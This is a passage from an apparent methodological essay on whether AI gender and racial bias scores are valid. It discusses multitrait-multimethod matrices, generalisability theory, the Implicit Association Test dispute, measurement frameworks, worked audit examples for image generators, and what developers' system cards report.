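The researcher specifies which construct and which probe each score depends on. A program then finds the values of a and b, called loadings, and the correlations between constructs that best reproduce the whole matrix.

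In the worked example, E-G and I-G could have loadings of 0.6 and 0.7 on gender-career association, which would give their correlation of 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7). Of the 0.47 correlation between E-G and E-R, 0.42 would come from the shared probe and 0.05 from a link between the constructs. If E-G also has a loading of 0.6 on the probe, the construct and the probe each account for 36% of its variance (0.6²). The remaining 28% is noise and anything specific to that score.

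Marsh and colleagues warn that the standard version of this analysis often fails to find a solution or produces impossible values, such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Experts disagree about which simpler version to use. Marsh and colleagues propose measuring each combination of construct and method in several ways, estimating the correlations without measurement error, and applying Campbell and Fiske's criteria with significance tests. For the matrix above, three versions of each measure would require 27 scores per system. Their demonstration used survey and test data from 18,047 people, a far larger sample than is available for encoders.

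Generalisability theory estimates how far a model's score depends on the conditions of measurement. It divides the variance in scores into differences between models, interactions between models and probes, and noise. The interaction variance is large if some models look most biased in embeddings and others in pictures. In a hypothetical case with a model variance of 4, an interaction variance of 6 and no noise, the reliability of a single probe, meaning the share of variance due to differences between models, is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.40. Averaging over four probes would raise it to 4 ÷ (4 + 6/4), or 0.73.

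*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares how much a model's preferred ordering of outcomes depends on the model alone with how much it depends on the pairing of model and instrument. When the pairing accounts for nearly all of the ordering, the score doesn't describe the model by itself. The same calculation would work for bias if occupations replaced outcomes.

The method also needs many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four safety benchmarks under four scaffolds, the software around a model that controls how it receives a task. The share of reliable information was 0.251, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879, so the model ranking could be worthless or quite dependable. The pairing of model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance. The study estimates that using eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the share of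 reliable information to 0.51.

Bias probes also have no common unit, so researchers would have to standardise the scores first. An average over several probes can be highly repeatable even if each measures something different. Generalisability theory is therefore better for deciding how many prompts, seeds and judges to use than for showing that the probes measure the same construct.

### Attempts to use the matrix on AI

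*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. The rows of its matrix are traits such as alignment and robustness, and the columns are ways of varying the input, such as paraphrasing or translating the prompt. The cells contain the names of metrics, with no correlations or data. Sakhawat and colleagues assume without testing that the framework's three main dimensions are independent, and they don't cover social bias. They acknowledge that filling in such a matrix would take a lot of computation.

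Desai and colleagues come closest to applying the approach to bias, although only in text. They compared how all their benchmarks for racial or gender bias rank the models. The gender and race parts of a single benchmark ranked the models more similarly than two benchmarks for gender bias did, when the reverse should be true. The design of a benchmark therefore affected the rankings more than the group it was about. E-G and E-R in the invented matrix show the same pattern.

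They also found a problem with discriminant validity in BBQ, a widely used test of bias in question answering. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

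Another test covered benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as well as sharing a concept did. The effect was especially strong for benchmarks scored by an AI judge, so a study of all four probes should use different judges for the pictures and the captions. Desai and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise many of the correlations.

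Some studies have tried parts of the method on chatbot bias. *Designing Psychometric Bias Measures for ChatBots* (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o 500 simulated personalities and scored each on three measures of racial bias. Each measure gave consistent results when repeated, but the correlations between measures were below 0.25. Because the study covers only racial bias, it can't show what else the measures pick up. It also compares personalities within one model, so it doesn't test whether the measures rank models in the same order. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) goes further by testing whether models that score as sexist on a questionnaire also use more sexist language in reference letters.

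Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, tested bias measures for text against eight criteria for validity and reliability. Their measure for word embeddings correlated strongly with trends in US employment, whereas some earlier measures correlated negatively or not at all. Such outside evidence is a useful addition to a matrix because agreement with employment data can't come from two probes sharing the same cosines. But it's relevant only if the probes are meant to measure how closely a model reflects society.

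A good matrix doesn't prove validity either. *EviDial* (2026) used five protocols to examine judgments of whether nine symptoms of depression could be assessed. The average correlation was higher for the same symptom under different protocols (0.738) than for different symptoms under the same protocol (0.309), as the third criterion requires. Both figures varied widely with the language of the material. They were 0.84 and 0.51 in Chinese, but 0.55 and 0.05 in English. *EviDial* states that the correlations don't independently confirm validity.

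### Bias as a sum of separate harms

The matrix assumes that a construct causes the scores. Anxiety makes people worry and sleep badly, so measures of worry and sleep should correlate. Psychologists call such a construct *reflective*. A *formative* construct is instead made up of its parts. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The signs needn't correlate for the total to be useful.

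Bias may be formative, meaning that it is the combined result of several independent causes rather than of one. Van der Wal and colleagues raise this question about gender bias in models. An image generator that always draws male engineers and a captioning model that often mislabels women both cause harm, even if the two problems are unrelated. In that case, a low correlation between measures of the two problems would not mean that either measure is flawed.

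This objection is strong against requiring every bias score to correlate with every other, but weaker against a matrix with narrow constructs, because two measures of the same part, such as two audits of how often a generator draws male engineers, should still agree. A formative score also needs a justification for how it weights its parts, and researchers can't substitute one part for the total. Anyone who uses an association test to predict biased captions assumes the two are related, whatever kind of construct bias is.

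### Models as a sample

Significance tests usually treat the data as a random sample from a population, but public models are the ones developers chose to train and release. A correlation among them may not hold for next year's models. Desai and colleagues checked this by separately analysing models released before and after October 2024, and found similar patterns in both groups. This is reassuring for text models from those years, but later models could still differ.

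For the encoder study, researchers could define the population themselves by training many encoders with randomly chosen data mixtures, sizes and seeds. They could then generalise to all the models that the same procedure could produce. This would be statistically cleaner, but developers don't choose their data at random, so the result might not apply to the models people use.

### The dispute over the Implicit Association Test

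Researchers adapted the association tests for AI from the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists have applied the matrix to the original test and still disagree about what that test measures. Early studies found low correlations between the test and questionnaires, and its creators took this as evidence that it measures a separate, implicit kind of attitude. *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019) objects that an invalid test would also correlate weakly with questionnaires. To show that implicit attitudes are distinct, researchers need at least two implicit tests that agree more with each other than with questionnaires.

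In data reported by Schimmack (2021) in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, the Implicit Association Test correlated more strongly with people's own ratings than with another implicit test. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.24 for race, and 0.63 and 0.38 for politics. In an earlier article, *The Implicit Association Test*, Schimmack estimated that about 20% of the variance in the race version reflects racial preferences.

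The replies to Schimmack dispute both the analysis and the standard for validity. *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* shows that other theoretically justified models of the same data lead to different conclusions. *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021) argues that Schimmack's findings are compatible with existing theories, and that evidence of validity can come from outside the matrix. Experiments are one source of such evidence. If a test's scores change when researchers change an association, the test must measure that association to some extent.

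The argument has continued despite a much larger study, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), in which researchers with opposing views collaborated to test 2,114 White Americans. Questionnaires explained about 45% of the variance in discriminatory behaviour in the laboratory, and indirect tests explained about an additional 2.5%.

Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, criticises its factor analysis. The implicit construct depends mainly on two nearly identical versions of the Implicit Association Test, and the analysis assumes that they share no method variance. Under that assumption, the estimated correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes is 0.41. Under a different assumption, the same data give about 0.74, with a 95% interval of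 0.56 to 0.92. Even with more than 2,000 people, the data can't test these assumptions well because the two versions are too similar.

A study of encoders could easily repeat this mistake by using WEAT and SC-EAT as its two measures of internal bias. Both use the same cosines, so factor analysis couldn't separate a bias in the encoder from a quirk of the cosines. Adding inversion wouldn't fully solve this, because its optimiser maximises a cosine from the same encoder. Researchers would also need an internal measure that isn't based on cosines. For example, they could remove the direction that separates men from women in a model's embeddings and measure how much its captions change.

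## What a bias score needs before it can support a claim

Most developers have two models rather than 85 encoders to correlate, and they want to say that one model is less gender-biased than the other. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows a procedure for such claims from the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair systems result from confusing a construct with the number used to measure it.

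Their clearest example comes from US healthcare. Hospitals use models to choose which patients get extra help with complex conditions, and many of these models use future cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients had lower past costs than White patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could therefore fail to select the patients who most needed help. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

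### From a concept to a tested score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same approach to generative AI. In practice it has four steps:

1. State the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a term such as "gender bias".
2. Narrow it to an explicit definition that says what to observe and how the observations combine into a score.
3. Build the instrument (the prompts, labelling rules, classifiers and formula) and apply it to a chosen sample.
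4. Test the instrument and its scores before relying on them.

Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first step to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests of stereotyping in language models, start with a general definition of a stereotype and leave the rest to paid annotators, who may disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. A written definition also lets people without technical training object to it. For example, disabled people might point out that a definition of demeaning text doesn't cover calling them "inspirational".

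The claim that image generator A is less gender-biased than generator B could mean that A draws men by default less often, links particular jobs to a gender less strongly, or more reliably follows requests to draw women. A could be better than B in one respect and worse in another, so a developer has to decide which to measure before testing.

If the developer chooses jobs, they could define bias as the distance between 50% and the share of people who look like women, averaged over prompts that name an occupation but no gender. Averaging distances prevents male-leaning mechanics and female-leaning nurses from cancelling out. Choosing 50% as the target is a value judgement. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really about values, and that people should discuss them as such.

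The instrument could consist of 100 occupations drawn at random from a national list, 20 pictures of each, a gender classifier, and rules for unclear figures and refused requests. Suppose A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.36. Part of each score may be due to chance. A generator that produced men and women with equal probability would still score about 0.09 with 20 pictures per occupation, and about 0.04 with 100. If B refuses many requests, it has fewer pictures per occupation, and its score could be higher for that reason alone.

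The choice of occupations also matters. If the difference between the generators varies across occupations with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average difference of 0.06 has a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.11. This interval barely excludes zero, so there is just enough evidence that A scores lower on occupations like these.

The classifier could still be wrong. Using more pictures averages out its random errors but not its systematic ones, a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies to language models as judges. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men overstate their height more often than women do and by more, so even a million profiles would give the wrong height difference between men and women. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men would make B look worse if B draws more short-haired women. To check for this,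 people could label a few hundred pictures from each generator and compare their labels with the classifier's.

If the result holds up, the developer can say that A's pictures of workers are closer to an even gender split. Calling A "less gender-biased" is a broader claim, because it also covers defaults and requests that the audit didn't test.

A precise definition also makes disagreement between probes easier to interpret. If two probes share a definition and give different results, at least one of them has a problem. If their definitions differ, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the probes or both.

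### Whether researchers must agree on what bias is

van der Wal and colleagues take a more relaxed view of definitions in their work on text models. Psychologists have made progress on intelligence without a consensus definition, and they think research on bias can do the same if each study states its assumptions. This is compatible with the four steps, which require a definition for each measurement but not one for the whole field.

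Some researchers would drop the term "bias" and measure specific harms instead. Van der Wal and colleagues agree that we can judge harm only in the setting where people use a system. Different treatment isn't always harmful, since a system that detects heart disease should take a patient's sex into account. But they still want measures of internal bias, to find the causes of harmful behaviour and to give developers an early warning, which they then test in each new application.

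Psychometrics was designed for people, so researchers have to decide what takes the place of the person being tested. For an image generator, this could be the weights, the weights with particular settings, or the whole product with its filters. An audit of the product doesn't support a claim about the weights, and its result may change when the developer edits a filter.

### A general measure and eight tests

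Bommasani and Liang went through the whole procedure for text. They define social bias as the divergence between a concept's observed associations with social groups and a set of reference associations. Their general measure, DivDist, has three steps:

1. Measure how strongly the concept is associated with each group.
2. Divide each value by the total, which gives every group a share p.
3. Calculate the distance from the reference shares p₀.

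With their default settings, the formula is:

bias = sum over all groups of |p − p₀|

Suppose 30 passages in a text link carpenters with men and 10 link them with women, giving shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 if the reference is an even split, and 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 if the reference is a workforce of 95% men.

Bommasani and Liang built five measures on this formula. Two are for text, using either human labels or counts of words that appear together. The other three are for word vectors, including vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. They then ran eight tests.

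| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity (do the scores look plausible?) | Scored eight strongly gendered occupations | All fitted US stereotypes except "librarian", which leaned male in Wikipedia |
| Content validity (does the measure match the definition?) | Compared the formula with the definition | A match by design |
| Convergent validity | Compared human labels with word counts | Correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 over eight occupations |
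| Predictive validity (do the scores predict something related?) | Compared word vectors with US employment | For gender, 0.83 over ten decades and 0.42 across 104 occupations |
| Hypothesis validity (can the scores help answer scientific questions?) | Studied bias amplification and debiasing | Mixed, as described below |
| Consequential validity (does using the measure do good?) | Added the measures to HELM, a language-model benchmark | Use on more than 30 models |
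| Agreement between annotators | Had five researchers label 40 passages | Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement |
| Sensitivity | Changed word lists and formulas | Correlations of 0.79 to 1.00 with the original scores |

This is far more testing than most bias measures get, but some of the evidence is weak. The correlation of 0.83 rests on ten decades, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.42 to 0.96. Two older measures, one of them based on WEAT, reached 0.71 and 0.76 on the same test, and these differences are too small to rank the three. Across the 104 occupations, both did better than the new measure (0.51 and 0.63 against 0.42). The test works well for identifying bad measures, such as one with a correlation of −0.65, but it doesn't show that the new one is best. The number of models in HELM shows that people use the measures, but it doesn't show that using them does any good.

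The protocol also does not test discriminant validity, one of the seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe. A score that partly reflected word frequency or vector quality could pass all eight tests.

The debiasing results are the most relevant to developers. In eight experiments, debiasing methods lowered the bias score they were designed to lower. On Bommasani and Liang's measure, bias fell in one of these, stayed the same in another and rose in the other six. But six of the eight experiments targeted the same flawed score. It adds a word's similarity to "man" and its similarity to "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other, so it can fall while the gap between the genders grows.

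To test for amplification, one study compared bias in the training data, internal vectors and output of GPT-2, an early language model. The vectors were more biased than the training text, but the generated text was slightly less biased. This looks like a bias that stays hidden until someone trains the model further, but some of the apparent amplification may come from a difference in measurement methods. The study measured the vectors with a classifier trained on human labels, and both sets of texts by counting words. On Wikipedia, human labels gave a stronger bias than word counts for seven of the eight occupations. For nurses, the scores were 0.37 and 0.10 on a scale that ends at 0.5.

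### Changes for pictures

The text measure needs the least adaptation. Generated pictures of carpenters replace the passages, and the labels record each person's apparent gender, with an extra category for unclear cases.

The version for word vectors doesn't transfer well, because CLIP's cosines between texts and pictures lie in a narrow range. If "carpenter" has a cosine of 0.262 with pictures of men and 0.258 with pictures of women, the shares are 0.504 and 0.496, and the bias score is only 0.008. A generator that draws men 90% of the time scores 0.80 on the same formula, but this doesn't show that it is 100 times as biased as the encoder. Counting the men and women among CLIP's top search results would give more meaningful shares, though the score would depend on the pool of pictures.

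The sensitivity test would have to vary the seeds, the judge, the picture set and the backgrounds as well as the word lists. The protocol would also need a discriminant test, such as a comparison with an indoor-outdoor score.

### Known groups, harms in use and equivalence

A *known-groups test* checks whether a score separates models already known to differ. Researchers could train copies of one image generator on four sets of pictures of engineers, in which 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the engineers are men, with three training runs per set. The bias score for engineers should rise with the share of men, and by more than it varies between runs on the same set. As a control, they could train more copies on gender-balanced pictures with darker lighting, which shouldn't change the score. Passing shows that the score responds to bias, but two released models may differ much less than the copies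 do.

*Predictive validity* requires an outcome measured outside the test. Suppose a newspaper uses CLIP to search its photo archive. Researchers could calculate an association score for each of 200 common queries, then record which photographs the editors publish over three months. The scores are useful if they predict the share of women in the published photographs better than the share of women in the archive does.

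The outcome can be faulty too. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending. Arrests miss many crimes and include some innocent people. Another tool based on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, and that agreement would give a false sense of security. User complaints have a similar weakness as a measure of harm, because some people are more likely to complain than others.

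A score has *equivalence* if it means the same thing for different groups, languages and types of model. The healthcare models' scores lacked it, because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs weren't equally healthy.

For pictures, researchers could compare a classifier's gender labels with human labels separately for each skin tone. Suppose the classifier recognises every man, 98% of lighter-skinned women and 85% of darker-skinned women. If a generator draws equal numbers of men and women in both groups, the audit will report 49% women among lighter-skinned people and 42.5% among darker-skinned people, a difference caused entirely by the classifier.

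Translation can cause a similar error. The German word "Lehrer" is grammatically masculine, so it doesn't leave gender open as "teacher" does. Researchers could add a prompt for "a person who teaches" in both languages and check whether the gap between the languages shrinks. Comparing types of model is even harder because only some can decline to choose a gender.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

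| Claim | Probe | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes an association | Association test | Similar results with other words and pictures, and a comparison with an untrained model |
| It shows a default under neutral prompts | Generation audit, or a graded inversion score for an encoder | Repeated seeds, reworded prompts, human checks of the labels and the refusal rate |
| It serves one group worse | Gap in accuracy or errors on the task in question | Enough pictures per group, and a gap that remains when the settings match |
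| It has been debiased | The probe that guided the correction and a different one that didn't | Improvement on both with new data, and no loss of accuracy or fit to the prompt |
| It is safe to deploy in hiring | A trial of the complete hiring system | Selection and error rates for each group of applicants, a sound measure of who was suitable, and monitoring after launch |

No probe in the first four rows can support the claim about hiring. Even if a model shows no measurable association, an employer could still use its output in a way that rejects qualified women. Wallach and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence, and that an instrument validated in one context needs new tests in another.

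### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic have published little evidence of this sort about pictures since OpenAI's 2025 audit of GPT-4o's image generator.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports a text-only bias test. A user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley and makes a request, and GPT-4o rates whether the responses differ in a harmfully stereotyped way. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased responses to them. OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use, which assumes that the prompts exaggerate bias by the same factor in every model. OpenAI says GPT-4o's ratings are consistent with human ratings. This is evidence of validity, but the description of the test doesn't include figures for the agreement or how much the score varies between runs.

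OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no main section on social bias. Its tests with image inputs measure whether the model responds safely to prohibited requests, so a model could pass them all and still describe women less accurately than men.

Anthropic lists three bias and integrity evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5, covering political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, the question-answering test whose scores partly reflect reasoning ability. BBQ covers social groups but uses only text. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic summarises bias results together with those for child safety, user wellbeing and its usage policy, and describes them as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it describes the results of a similar set of tests as mixed. These summaries are too broad to support any of the table's claims when applied to images.

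### The cost of better evidence

Developers may object that all this takes too much time and money. Wallach and colleagues concede that adopting their framework will be a lot of work, but say that anyone who already thinks about their assumptions can write them down with little extra effort. They add that consulting social scientists is optional, though wise when the stakes are high.

The basic checks are also cheap. Auditing 100 occupations with 20 pictures each, three times over, takes 6,000 pictures per model, which would cost $240 at an assumed four cents per picture. At ten seconds per picture, a person can label 200 in about 33 minutes. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, three seeds were much more reliable than one. Trials in real use cost much more, but a developer needs them only for claims about real use.

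A second method helps even when a developer is comparing only two models, which are too few for a correlation. Two unrelated probes would rank the same model as less biased about half the time, so their agreement adds only modest support. Disagreement is more informative. If model A does better than model B in an audit but worse on caption errors for women, the developer should report both results and drop the general claim that A is less gender-biased.
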